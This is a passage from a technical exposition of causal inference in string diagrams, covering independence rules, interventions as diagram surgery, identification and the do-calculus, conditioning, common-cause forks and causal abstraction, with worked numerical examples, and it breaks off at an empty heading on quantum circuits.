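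The XOR case also breaks a rule called composition, which would infer Z ⊥ (X, Y) from Z ⊥ X and Z ⊥ Y. With two fair coins, Z is independent of each coin separately, but the pair determines it. The three notions of independence differ in which rules they obey:

| Rule | Statistical independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semigraphoid rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | No | Yes | No |
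| Composition | No | Yes | Yes |

The middle row matters most for variables that depend deterministically on one another, because any criterion that satisfies the intersection property will get some of their independences wrong.

### Which approach suits several levels of description

The two approaches are closely related despite their different vocabularies. Garrabrant and colleagues turn a causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. The rain model gets five factors: the weather, the reading if it rains, the reading if it doesn't, the alarm on a wet reading and the alarm on a dry one. Structural independence among the original variables then coincides with d-separation. Fritz uses the same construction to prove that any channel between finite sets equals a deterministic function with an independent random input. A factored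 space is therefore a string diagram in which all the randomness comes from separate sources at the bottom and every other box is deterministic. If we slide every copy down to the sources, two variables stay connected only if some source feeds both of them. Without conditioning, this matches the test for overlapping histories, except where a box ignores one of its inputs.

With conditioning, histories and the cutting test can give different results, because histories depend on what the boxes compute as well as on how they are wired. Suppose a box encodes two coin flips as one number from 0 to 3. The number determines both flips, so the flips are independent given the number, and both conditional histories are empty. The cutting test does not detect this independence, because the box still connects the two flips after its output wire is cut.

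Factored spaces, where they apply, are the better tool for independence between levels. A gas's temperature and its molecules' energies are variables in the same model, and one definition of independence covers any mixture of them. Lorenz and Tull, like most researchers on causal abstraction, put the levels into separate models and relate them by a map. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that people do this because no causal graph can represent both levels correctly. Histories also order variables in time, with X before Y if the history of X is contained in that of Y. The temperature and the full list of energies are simultaneous by this definition.

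The theorem, however, requires a finite set of worlds, so it applies to the gas only after someone rounds the energies. The number of factors also grows quickly, since a variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 factors. String diagrams handle continuous variables and require only the wiring and a list of which boxes are deterministic. They can also represent interventions, whereas *Factored Space Models* defines only independence and time.

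Neither approach provides a way to find the right decomposition. Any finite distribution has a factored space model with a single factor, and in that model no two non-constant variables are structurally independent. Everything we can learn about a system from the theory depends on the choice of factors, just as the result of the cutting test depends on the choice of diagram.

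## Interventions as changes to a diagram

The cutting test for independence removes wires but leaves the boxes in place, because it concerns what people can learn by observing a system. An intervention changes the system itself, so it also changes a box.

Suppose U is whether a patient is in good general health, A is whether the patient takes a supplement, and B is whether the patient recovers from an illness. Half of all patients are healthy, so P(U = 1) = 0.5. Healthy patients take the supplement with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. The probability of recovery is

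P(B = 1 | A, U) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5U.

The supplement adds 0.2 to the probability of recovery, whatever the patient's health. U is a confounder, a common cause of A and B that distorts the apparent effect of one on the other.

In the string diagram of this model, the box for U is at the bottom and has no inputs. Its output wire splits into two copies, one entering the box for A and the other entering the box for B. The output wire from A's box also splits, with one copy entering B's box and the other running to the top of the diagram as an output. The wire from B's box also runs to the top as an output.

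To draw do(A = 1), we replace A's box with a box that has no inputs and always outputs 1. The copy of U's wire that went into the old box now leads nowhere, so we can erase it. B's box still takes U and A as inputs, but U no longer affects A.

The two diagrams give different recovery probabilities. By Bayes' rule, 80% of the patients who take the supplement are healthy, so observing A = 1 gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. In the cut diagram, half of the patients are healthy, as in the whole population, so do(A = 1) gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

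| P(B = 1) | A = 1 | A = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Setting A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

### Surgery as a functor

Jacobs and colleagues define this surgery as a functor, cut_A, from the category of diagrams to itself. It replaces every box that produces A with one that discards its inputs and outputs a uniformly random value, and it leaves all other boxes unchanged. This is closer to a randomised trial than to imposing a single value. Conditioning on A = 1 in the trial's results gives 0.55, and conditioning on A = 0 gives 0.35, so one cut covers both interventions. The construction needs a uniform distribution, which is not part of the definition of a Markov category and does not exist on the real line.

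A causal model is a functor F from diagrams to channels, so the model after the intervention is cut_A followed by F. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull allow any new box in place of the old one. A new box that produces A = 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the patient's health, gives a recovery probability of 0.53. They also allow removing the old box without replacing it, which leaves A as an open input and turns the diagram into a channel from A to B. Englberger and Dhami also draw P(B | do(A)), as part of a framework for comparing detailed and coarse models.

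Textbooks describe an intervention either as deleting the arrows into a variable or as replacing its mechanism with a constant. Surgery on a string diagram does both at once, because removing a box also removes the wires into it. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves without category theory that the two descriptions leave the same dependencies among the variables of a deterministic model, and checks the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The graph and the mechanisms agree after every intervention only if each arrow represents an actual dependence, because an arrow that represents no dependence stays in place when arrows elsewhere are deleted. Deleting arrows also cannot distinguish do(A = 0) from do(A = 1), since both interventions delete the same arrows.

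So far, the diagrams restate Pearl's definition. They are useful mainly because they keep the wiring and the imposed value in one object.

### When observations are enough

Researchers often have data only from the undisturbed system. Identification is the problem of computing the effect of an intervention from such data and a causal graph. The supplement's effect cannot be identified if U is hidden. To see why, suppose that health has no effect on recovery and that P(B = 1 | A) = 0.2 + 0.5A. The joint distribution of A and B is the same as before, but P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) is now 0.70 instead of 0.55.

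An additional variable can help. Jacobs and colleagues use one of Pearl's examples, in which a hidden factor affects both smoking and cancer. The additional variable is tar in the lungs. Smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the hidden factor does not affect tar directly. In their invented data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer.

Their method removes the box for tar from the diagram, which leaves a diagram with a hole in it, called a comb. The comb first outputs whether the person smokes, then receives a tar level, and finally outputs whether the person gets cancer. The data give the tar box directly, as P(t | s). Dividing the joint distribution by P(t | s) gives the comb, P(s) P(c | s, t). Joining the two pieces again would only rebuild the data. If we instead feed a chosen value of s into the tar box and ignore the value that the comb produces, we get

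P(c | do(s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) Σ_s′ P(s′) P(c | s′, t).

The result is 54% for smokers and 25% for non-smokers. Smoking therefore roughly doubles the risk in these data, although the raw figures suggest that it more than triples the risk.

The formula is Pearl's front-door adjustment, which is older than the diagrams. The paper's general theorem covers interventions on a single variable X. When each hidden variable has no parents and exactly two observed children, the theorem's condition is equivalent to one that Jin Tian and Pearl had already found, which is that no chain of hidden common causes connects X to any of its children. The supplement example does not meet this condition, because U connects A to its child B. The theorem also covers other patterns of hidden variables, but the paper proves only that its condition is sufficient, whereas Tian and Pearl showed that theirs is also necessary.

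By 2006 the classical theory could handle interventions on any set of variables, using the ID algorithm of Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) describes this algorithm. Any formula it returns is correct, and it fails only when the graph contains a structure called a hedge. In that case, two models can have the same observed distribution but different effects, like the two supplement models above.

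### Pearl's rules and a version without probabilities

Each step of the ID algorithm follows from ordinary probability and the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for simplifying expressions that mix observations and interventions. Each rule applies when X and W together d-separate Y from Z in a modified graph.

- Rule 1, ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the condition holds after we delete the arrows into X.
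- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and out of Z.
- Rule 3, ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if it holds after we delete the arrows into X and then those into the members of Z that are not ancestors of W.

Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-calculus*, prove similar rules in the free Markov category of a graph, without assigning probabilities to the boxes. For sets of variables X and Y, they write [Y ‖ X] for the diagram that takes X as input and produces Y. This diagram contains the boxes of all variables that affect Y by a route that avoids X. In the supplement example, [B ‖ A] contains the boxes for U and B but not A's.

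Their conditions concern treks. A forward trek from Z to Y is a directed path from Z to Y. A backward trek is either a directed path from Y to Z or a pair of directed paths from a common source, one to Z and one to Y. A trek counts only if it meets Z and Y at its ends and nowhere else, and X blocks a trek if X contains one of the trek's variables.

- If X blocks every forward trek from Z to Y, then [Y ‖ X, Z] equals [Y ‖ X] with Z discarded. This corresponds to Rule 3.
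- If X blocks every backward trek, then [Z, Y ‖ X] splits into [Z ‖ X] followed by [Y ‖ X, Z]. This corresponds to Rule 2.
- If X blocks both kinds, then [Z, Y ‖ X] splits into separate diagrams [Z ‖ X] and [Y ‖ X]. This corresponds to Rule 1.

Colliders do not appear, because X is set by intervention and there is no observed W that could link the causes of a common effect.

The supplement example shows how the proofs work. The trek A ← U → B is a backward trek, and if X is empty, nothing blocks it. The diagram [A, B] contains one U box, whose output splits into two copies. The diagram [A] followed by [B ‖ A] contains two U boxes, one for each part, as if the patient's health at the time of recovery were independent of their health when they took the supplement. The rules for redrawing never merge two boxes that affect an output, so the diagrams are different. P(A = 1, B = 1) also differs,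 at 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 in the first diagram and 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 in the second. When X blocks every backward trek, no box occurs in both parts, and the composite contains exactly the boxes of the original diagram.

In the free category, each of the three conditions is both necessary and sufficient. Functors preserve equations between diagrams, so the conditions are also sufficient in every model, including possibilistic ones, but they are not always necessary. For example, in a deterministic model the split in the second rule always works, because setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing.

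Yin and Zhang also make a small correction to Fong's thesis, which states that a diagram can connect an input v to an output w only if v is an ancestor of w. They show that this fails in Fong's category but holds after adding the requirement that discarding a box's output equals discarding its inputs.

### What "as strong as the full version" means

For ordinary probabilities, each of Yin and Zhang's rules is the special case of Pearl's corresponding rule in which W is empty. Yin and Zhang nevertheless call their version "as strong as the full version", meaning that the special cases and the ordinary rules of probability together imply Pearl's full rules, provided that every combination of values has positive probability.

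They sketch a proof that first recovers the causal model's factorisation. Take any variable V. No backward trek leads from its parents to V without passing through another parent, so Rule 2 gives P(V | do(parents)) = P(V | parents). For the same reason, Rule 2 lets us replace do with observation for the set of all non-descendants of V. Every forward trek into V passes through a parent, so by Rule 3 setting all the non-descendants has the same effect on V as setting only the parents. Combining these equations gives

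P(V | non-descendants) = P(V | parents).

If this equation holds for every V, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms. The same argument works after any intervention, once we delete the arrows into the variables that the intervention sets. Pearl's three rules follow from these factorisations by ordinary probability theory.

The supplement shows how the special rules can handle the confounder U when it is observed. Probability theory gives P(B | do(A)) = Σ_u P(u | do(A)) P(B | do(A), u). Rule 3 reduces the first factor to P(u), because no directed path leads from A to U. Applying Rule 2 twice turns the second factor into P(B | do(A), do(u)) and then into P(B | A, u). For A = 1, the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, as before.

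The equivalence therefore depends on probabilistic conditioning. The free category has no diagram that leads from an effect back to its cause, so the rules inside it are weaker than Pearl's. Yin and Zhang regard this as an advantage because it separates the causal part of the do-calculus from the purely probabilistic part. For probabilistic models, their rules are simpler than Pearl's and have the same consequences.

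It also has the same limits. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that the do-calculus is complete for the classical problem, meaning it can derive every effect that the data determine. But the paper shows that it is incomplete when the data can be any collection of observed and experimental distributions. In the counterexample, the joint distributions of three pairs of variables determine that of a fourth pair, but no sequence of do-calculus steps derives it. As the paper defines it, a derivation can only rewrite terms already present, so a method that introduces new quantities could still succeed.

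### An identification algorithm for any kind of box

Cakiqi and Little (2024), in *Algorithmic syntactic causal identification*, drop the assumption that the boxes contain probabilities. They start from Richardson and co-authors' simpler form of the ID algorithm and translate it into operations on a list of boxes, each with its input and output wires.

In the graph, a two-headed arrow joins two variables that share a hidden cause, and a district is a set of variables connected by such arrows. A variable is fixable if none of its descendants belongs to its own district. Fixing it means removing its box and turning its wire into an input. The algorithm has four steps:

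1. Remove the variables that the intervention sets, and keep the outcome and its remaining ancestors.
2. Divide these into districts.
3. For each district, return to the full model and fix all variables outside the district one at a time, each at a point when it is fixable. If no order works, stop without an answer.
4. Join the resulting pieces and hide every variable except the outcome.

In the smoking example, tar and cancer remain after the first step and form separate districts. For the cancer district, smoking is not fixable at first, because cancer descends from it and the two share a hidden cause. But tar is fixable, and fixing it removes the path from smoking to cancer, which makes smoking fixable too. Fixing both produces a channel from tar to cancer. The tar district produces a channel from smoking to tar, and joining the two channels gives the front-door formula. In the supplement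 example with U hidden, A never becomes fixable, so the algorithm stops.

The procedure never divides by a probability, so it applies to other systems of connected processes. Cakiqi and Little mention relational databases, hardware description languages, distributed systems and most modern machine learning algorithms. In the possibilistic case, if every combination of smoking and tar can occur, cancer is possible under do(smoking) when smoking can lead to a tar level at which someone, smoker or not, could get cancer. The algorithm also handles several interventions at once and needs no manual redrawing, unlike the earlier diagrammatic methods.

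The algorithm needs a model in which each box takes all earlier variables as inputs. In probability, conditionals supply these boxes from the data, but in other settings someone has to provide them. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition. The classical proof that no answer exists when the algorithm fails uses pairs of probabilistic models, so it does not automatically rule out an answer for databases or circuits. The result extends an existing algorithm to more settings, using the classical strategy for finding the answer.

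### Conditioning one piece at a time

Conditioning is awkward in diagrams because it involves rescaling. To condition on A = 1, we keep the outcomes with A = 1 and divide by their total probability, which can depend on the whole diagram. Lorenz and Tull draw a shaded box around the part that needs rescaling and give rules for moving other boxes out of it. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) adds a rule for removing the shaded box. If a variable takes every value with positive probability, and we copy it and condition one copy on a value, the other copy has that value with certainty, so a plain wire can replace the shaded box.

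For the supplement, we start with a shaded box around the whole diagram and move B's box out. Bayes' rule then turns A's box into a reversed channel from A to U, and the new rule removes the shading. A now feeds B's box both directly and through the reversed channel, which gives 0.70 for A = 1 and 0.20 for A = 0. To intervene instead of observing, we perform surgery first. In this example, the only difference is that the same steps produce no reversed channel, because nothing links A to U, and the results are 0.55 for A = 1 and 0.35 for A = 0.

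The method produces a channel for all inputs at once. In a medical network for diagnosing childhood disease, Jacobs, Széles and Stein use one diagram to obtain the answers for six combinations of evidence, then confirm them with six separate queries in standard software. Ordinary inference can therefore produce the same numbers, but the method also provides a reusable component that a hospital could compute in advance. In the smoking example, the method gives the same 54% and 25% as the comb.

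A counterfactual example shows the benefit of having the whole channel. In a known textbook model, the chance of survival is 25% with treatment and 40% without it. The diagram for asking what would have happened to a particular patient contains actual and hypothetical versions of the deterministic mechanisms, which share the same random inputs. In the original source, an untreated patient who died would have had about a 2% chance of surviving with treatment. The whole channel also gives the answer for an untreated patient who survived, who would have had only an 11% chance with treatment.

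The removal rule depends on full support, the requirement that every value have positive probability. If smokers always had tar and nonsmokers never did, there would be no data on smokers without tar, and the method could not recover how smoking and tar together relate to cancer. Kivva and colleagues, who do not use string diagrams, state the positivity requirement explicitly and call it crucial in the literature, although Lorenz and Tull suggest that conventional work glosses over such conditions. The 2025 method also currently works only for discrete probability, because one of its axioms fails for continuous variables.

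### Two kinds of common cause

In all the causal models so far, each box produces one variable. String diagrams also allow boxes with several outputs, and Otsuka, Hayashi and colleagues use such boxes in *Modeling Causal Processes* to address a problem that the philosopher Wesley Salmon raised about common causes.

Usually, two effects of a common cause become independent once we know the cause, as when two diners fall ill after eating from the same contaminated pot. Salmon called this a conjunctive fork. In an interactive fork, the effects remain dependent even when we know the cause. Suppose a billiard shot has a 0.5 probability of sinking both the cue ball and the eight-ball, and otherwise sinks neither. Each ball goes in with probability 0.5, so if the two were independent given the shot, both would go in with probability 0.25 rather than 0.5.

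An ordinary causal graph draws both the conjunctive fork and the interactive fork as A ← C → B. In a string diagram, the conjunctive fork copies C and sends the copies into separate boxes, which is how conditional independence is defined. The interactive fork has a single box for the collision, with one input and two outputs, which can represent any joint distribution of A and B given C. Copying means that the cause acts on each effect independently, though the cause doesn't have to be physically duplicated. Copying therefore suits contaminated food, but not a fixed supply of calories that the diners have to share.

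Philosophers had already proposed ways to handle interactive forks in ordinary graphs. Some argue that the graph omits the real common cause, such as the exact motion of the balls after the collision. Others add a special mark for causes that leave their effects dependent. Otsuka and colleagues object that the first reply requires critics to prove that no such cause exists, and that the second is ad hoc because it doesn't explain why there are two kinds of fork.

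They also suggest that string diagrams can represent strictly more than Bayesian networks, but leave a detailed analysis to later work. For finite variables, whether this holds depends on whether the network may include hidden variables. We can use Fritz's method of moving a finite channel's randomness into a separate input to replace the collision box with two single-output boxes that share a hidden random source. An ordinary graph with a hidden common cause then gives the same probabilities. The string diagram has the advantage that it doesn't treat this source as another variable in the world that someone might measure or change.

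Boxes with several outputs also complicate surgery. To set the position of the eight-ball alone, we have to discard the collision box's output for that ball and put a new value in its place. We cannot remove the whole box, because it also produces the cue ball's output. Lorenz and Tull avoid the issue by requiring every box in a causal model to have exactly one output, so that each variable has its own mechanism, which an intervention can replace.

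## Matching a detailed causal model to a coarse one

A quantity that is easy to measure can still be a poor target for intervention. Doctors once considered total blood cholesterol an important cause of heart disease, and researchers tested this with diets that raised or lowered it in patients. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that some of these experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite.

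The total adds up two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

risk = 0.3 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL.

A diet that produces LDL = 2 and HDL = 1 gives a heart disease risk of 0.4, and a diet that produces LDL = 1 and HDL = 2 gives a risk of 0.2, though the total is 3 in both cases. A coarse model in which the total causes heart disease has only one risk for do(total = 3), so it is wrong about at least one of the diets. Larger experiments would not help, because the researchers are carrying out different interventions under the same name.

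### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turn this diagnosis into a definition. Their models consist of structural equations, which compute each variable from other variables and a noise term. Each model also comes with a list of allowed interventions, which can be short. In one example, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains. Someone can remove either bulb or both but cannot keep out the daylight, so the list includes interventions on the bulbs but none on the light itself.

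Comparing a detailed model with a coarse one takes two maps. The abstraction map τ sends each detailed state to a coarse state, and a separate map ω sends each allowed detailed intervention to a coarse intervention. The coarse model H is an exact transformation of the detailed model L if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the results must give the same distribution as translating the intervention into the coarse model and running that model.

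The map ω must meet two more conditions. First, every allowed coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart, so anyone who can carry out the detailed interventions can also carry out the coarse ones. Second, ω must preserve order. Removing both bulbs extends removing one, so the coarse version of removing both must extend, or equal, the coarse version of removing one. Rubenstein and colleagues show that exact transformations compose, so summarizing a model exactly and then summarizing the result exactly gives an exact summary of the original.

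Total cholesterol fails this test if both diets are on the list, since both correspond to do(total = 3) but lead to different risks. An intervention on LDL alone, such as do(LDL = 2), has no suitable translation because it leaves the total free to vary with HDL, whereas a coarse intervention has to hold some coarse variable fixed.

A shorter list can rescue the total. If every allowed diet produced twice as much LDL as HDL, each total would correspond to a single mixture, and the risk would be 0.3 + total/30. A total or an average also works when all its parts have the same effect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for linear models with n causes and m effects, in which

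Y_i = Σ_j a_ij X_j + noise.

Each cause X_j contributes (Σ_i a_ij) X_j to the sum of the effects. If Σ_i a_ij is the same number a for every cause, only the sum of the causes matters, and the averages obey

Ȳ = (an/m) X̄ + noise.

The cholesterol example has one effect, with coefficients 0.1 and −0.1, so it does not meet the condition.

### Loopholes in the definition

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) object that some exact transformations are not summaries in any ordinary sense. For example, suppose two unrelated models allow no intervention except doing nothing, and the background conditions are fixed so that only one outcome can occur in each. If τ sends every state of one model to the only possible outcome of the other, the equation holds. A map in the other direction can be defined the same way, so each model counts as a coarse version of the other.

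To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation. For every distribution over the detailed model's background conditions, some distribution over the coarse model's background conditions must make the transformation exact. A convenient choice of distribution then can't hide a difference between the models.

A convenient choice of ω can still relate two models with different causal structures. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, and that the two variables are unrelated in the second. The first model allows only do(X₁ = x), and the second allows only do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x). Both interventions result in X₁ = X₂ = x. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω maps each intervention to its counterpart in the other model, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Beckers and Halpern argue that if τ leaves every state unchanged,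 ω should leave every intervention unchanged too.

The coarse model can contain more detail than the original. For example, it can add a switch that affects every other variable. If off has probability 0, the variables can behave arbitrarily when the switch is off, and the enlarged model is still a uniform transformation of the original. Beckers and Halpern exclude this case by requiring τ to reach every coarse state.

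### Deriving interventions from the summary

Beckers and Halpern remove the freedom in choosing ω by computing it from τ. They apply τ to all the detailed states that agree with a given intervention. If the results are exactly the coarse states that agree with some coarse intervention, ω maps the detailed intervention to that coarse one. Otherwise, the detailed intervention has no coarse counterpart.

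They illustrate this with 99 people who vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The detailed model contains every vote. The coarse model contains the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the proposal passes. Suppose someone fixes all the votes in the first group, 20 of them as yes. The remaining votes can still be anything, so the matching coarse states are exactly those in which G₁, the number of yes votes in the first group, is 20. The counterpart is therefore do(G₁ = 20). Fixing a single vote as yes excludes only the coarse states in which that voter's group has no yes votes. No coarse intervention excludes just those states, so fixing a single yes vote has no counterpart.

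Beckers and Halpern use the derived map in three definitions, each stricter than the one before:

- In a **τ-abstraction**, τ reaches every coarse state, and the allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed detailed ones. A further map, which must reach every coarse background condition, translates the detailed background conditions so that the models agree under every allowed intervention.
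- In a **strong abstraction**, this holds when we allow every detailed intervention that has a counterpart, and these counterparts include every possible coarse intervention.
- A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. Some detailed variables may belong to no group, and the coarse model omits them.

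The voting model becomes a constructive abstraction once we allow interventions on whole groups of voters, because each group affects the result only through its number of yes votes.

Some useful summaries are not strong abstractions. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples describes an object by its mass m, velocity v and height h, and summarises these by the kinetic energy ½mv² and the potential energy 9.81mh. Fixing only the mass rules out no combination of energies, because a suitable velocity and height can produce any of them, so the derived intervention on the energies is to do nothing. But if v = h = 1, doubling the mass doubles both energies. The energies still form a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set mass, velocity and height together.

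Another example is a square image of 10,000 black or white pixels. The coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half, which share 2,500 pixels. If the upper half is entirely black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels, so an intervention can't set the two counts independently. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction, but it isn't a strong abstraction, because that would have to include impossible interventions such as setting the upper count to 5,000 and the left count to 0.

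Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose a drug has four doses, from 0 to 3, and patients can have no response (0), a mild response (1) or a strong response (2). The detailed model gives the probability of each response under do(dose):

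| Dose | None | Mild | Strong | Any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If we group doses 0 and 1 as "low", doses 2 and 3 as "high", and mild and strong responses as "some", then each low dose produces some response with probability 0.2 and each high dose with probability 0.7. A coarse model with these two probabilities is correct about every intervention it can describe. It doesn't distinguish strong responses from mild ones, so it leaves out the fact that strong responses are three times as likely at dose 1 as at dose 0.

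Whether we can merge doses depends on how we group the responses. If we merge "none" with "mild", the probabilities of a strong response at the four doses are 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50, so we can't merge any two doses. Merging "none" with "strong" doesn't allow any merging of doses either, because the probability of a mild response also differs at every dose.

If the second row of the table is instead 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability of some response is 0.2 at dose 0 and 0.4 at dose 1, so "do(low dose)" has no single answer. Averaging the two probabilities can produce a coarse model that matches everything people observe but still fails as a causal model. If half of the low-dose patients received each dose, 30% of them would respond, and a coarse model with the number 0.3 would fit the data perfectly. But it would be wrong for a doctor who prescribes either dose, and it would stop fitting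 the data if the proportions of patients on each dose changed.

### The check as a commuting square

Let P be the channel from doses to responses in the detailed model, and let Q be the corresponding channel in the coarse model. Let τ_X be the function that groups the doses and τ_Y the function that groups the responses. The check in the dose example is the equation

τ_Y ∘ P = Q ∘ τ_X.

Both sides are channels from the four doses to "none" or "some". For dose 1 in the original table, the left side adds the probabilities of mild and strong responses, 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. The right side maps dose 1 to "low", for which the coarse model also gives 0.2. With the altered row, the left side gives 0.2 for dose 0 and 0.4 for dose 1. The right side must give the same number for both doses because τ_X merges them, so no choice of Q satisfies the equation.

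This is the condition for a natural transformation. The syntax has two wires, dose and response, and one box between them for the effect of do(dose). One functor assigns the detailed sets of values to the wires and the channel P to the box, and another assigns the coarse sets and the channel Q. The maps τ_X and τ_Y form the natural transformation from the first functor to the second.

At most one coarse model Q can satisfy the equation, because every coarse dose comes from at least one detailed dose. Such a Q exists exactly when all the detailed doses within a group give the same probabilities for the summarised responses. Choosing the groups is harder than finding Q, which takes only simple arithmetic once the groups are fixed.

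### Queries, and abstractions that go up or down

We usually use a model to answer more than one such question, which Lorenz and Tull call queries. Besides the functor that assigns a channel to each mechanism, they give each model a second that assigns a channel to each query, such as "the response given do(dose)" or "the joint distribution of all variables". An abstraction only has to match the answers to queries, so the mechanisms of the two models need not correspond one to one.

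To compare two models, we assign each coarse variable X a list π(X) of detailed variables and a function τ_X from their values to the values of X. For the first group of voters, π(G₁) is the list of 33 votes and τ_G₁ counts the yes votes. When the sets of values are finite, each τ_X must reach every value of X. In general, Lorenz and Tull let the wires of a query stand for any collection of values, such as all of a model's outputs together.

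In a downward abstraction, π also sends each coarse query to a detailed query, and for every coarse query Q,

τ ∘ π(Q) = Q ∘ τ.

In the dose example, π sends "response given do(dose group)" to "response given do(dose)". Neither query specifies a dose, so each is a channel with an open input. The functions τ then form a natural transformation between the functors that map the queries to their answers.

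Most of the earlier literature instead uses interventions that set variables to particular values. These are hard to map downwards, because do(low dose) could become either do(X = 0) or do(X = 1). An upward abstraction avoids this choice by using a map ω from detailed queries to coarse ones, which sends both to do(low dose). The map can be undefined for some detailed queries, such as fixing a single vote, but every coarse query must be the image of some detailed one. The consistency equation is the same as before, with ω(Q_L) as the coarse version of the detailed query Q_L.

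Lorenz and Tull prove that every downward abstraction whose τ reaches every coarse value produces an upward one. The proof consists of supplying a value to the open input. If we put a particular dose x into both sides of the dose equation, we get

τ_Y ∘ P ∘ x = Q ∘ τ_X(x).

The left side is the summarised result of do(X = x), and the right side is the result of do(dose group = τ_X(x)). We can therefore define ω to send each do(X = x) to do(dose group = τ_X(x)), and the required equation then holds. A single equation between channels replaces a separate condition for each value.

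Not every upward abstraction arises in this way, but Lorenz and Tull show that each one is equivalent to a pair of downward abstractions that meet at an intermediate model. In the dose example, the intermediate model keeps four separate interventions but has only coarse results for them. One downward abstraction relates the intermediate model to the detailed one, and the other records which of the intermediate model's interventions share a coarse name.

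### Earlier definitions as choices of queries

Several existing notions of abstraction then differ only in their queries and in the direction of the map between them:

| Notion | Queries | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | One for each allowed intervention, from all the inputs to all the outputs | Upward |
| Constructive abstraction | do(S) for every set S of coarse variables that have mechanisms, with the values left open | Downward |
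| Interchange abstraction | Interventions that use values from other runs of the same model | Downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Several hypothetical interventions on the same case, with the values left open | Downward |
| Q-τ consistency | A chosen set of counterfactual queries with particular values | Upward |

The inputs and outputs of the queries determine how freely τ can mix variables. In a constructive abstraction, every variable has its own wire, so τ has a separate function for each coarse variable, each using its own group of detailed variables. The queries for an exact transformation have one wire for all the inputs and one for all the outputs, so a coarse variable can depend on any combination of detailed variables, and two coarse variables can depend on some of the same ones. Lorenz and Tull use this freedom for distributed abstractions, which apply a reversible change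 of variables before the grouping. Interchange interventions were developed for neural networks, where arbitrary values may never occur in practice.

Lorenz and Tull modify the definition of an exact transformation. Their version requires τ to reach every coarse state, as Beckers and Halpern recommend, and allows interventions that replace a mechanism with any other mechanism. It also drops the requirement that ω preserve order. They suggest this could be replaced by a requirement that ω respect sequences of interventions, so that translating two interventions and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then translating the result. The new requirement implies the original one, and every constructive abstraction satisfies it.

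Leaving inputs open also accounts for uniform transformations. Beckers and Halpern prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when some function translates the detailed background conditions into coarse ones so that the models agree in every case. If we draw the background conditions as open input wires, this function is the part of τ that acts on those wires. An equation between channels has to hold for every input, so it also holds for every distribution over them. Nobody can make unrelated models match by choosing a special distribution, so the equation already includes the condition that Beckers and Halpern had to add.

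### Counterfactuals

Two models can make the same predictions for every intervention but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. A counterfactual query compares hypothetical treatments of the same patient by running a copy of the deterministic mechanisms for each treatment, with the same noise in every copy.

In the original dose table, 20% of patients respond to dose 0 and 20% respond to dose 1. Suppose that these are different patients. In the detailed model, exactly one of the two doses would then produce a response in 40% of patients. In the coarse model, both treatments are do(low dose), so each patient receives the same treatment twice with the same noise. The two results always agree, and the corresponding figure is 0%. The coarse model is a valid constructive abstraction, but it would be a counterfactual abstraction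 only if the same patients responded to both low doses.

Lorenz and Tull express this stricter requirement with the equation they use for interventions, applied to a larger set of queries. Q-τ consistency is weaker because it covers only a chosen list of counterfactual questions with particular values. A researcher can therefore require a coarse model to be right about certain counterfactuals without requiring it to be right about all.

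### Quantum circuits

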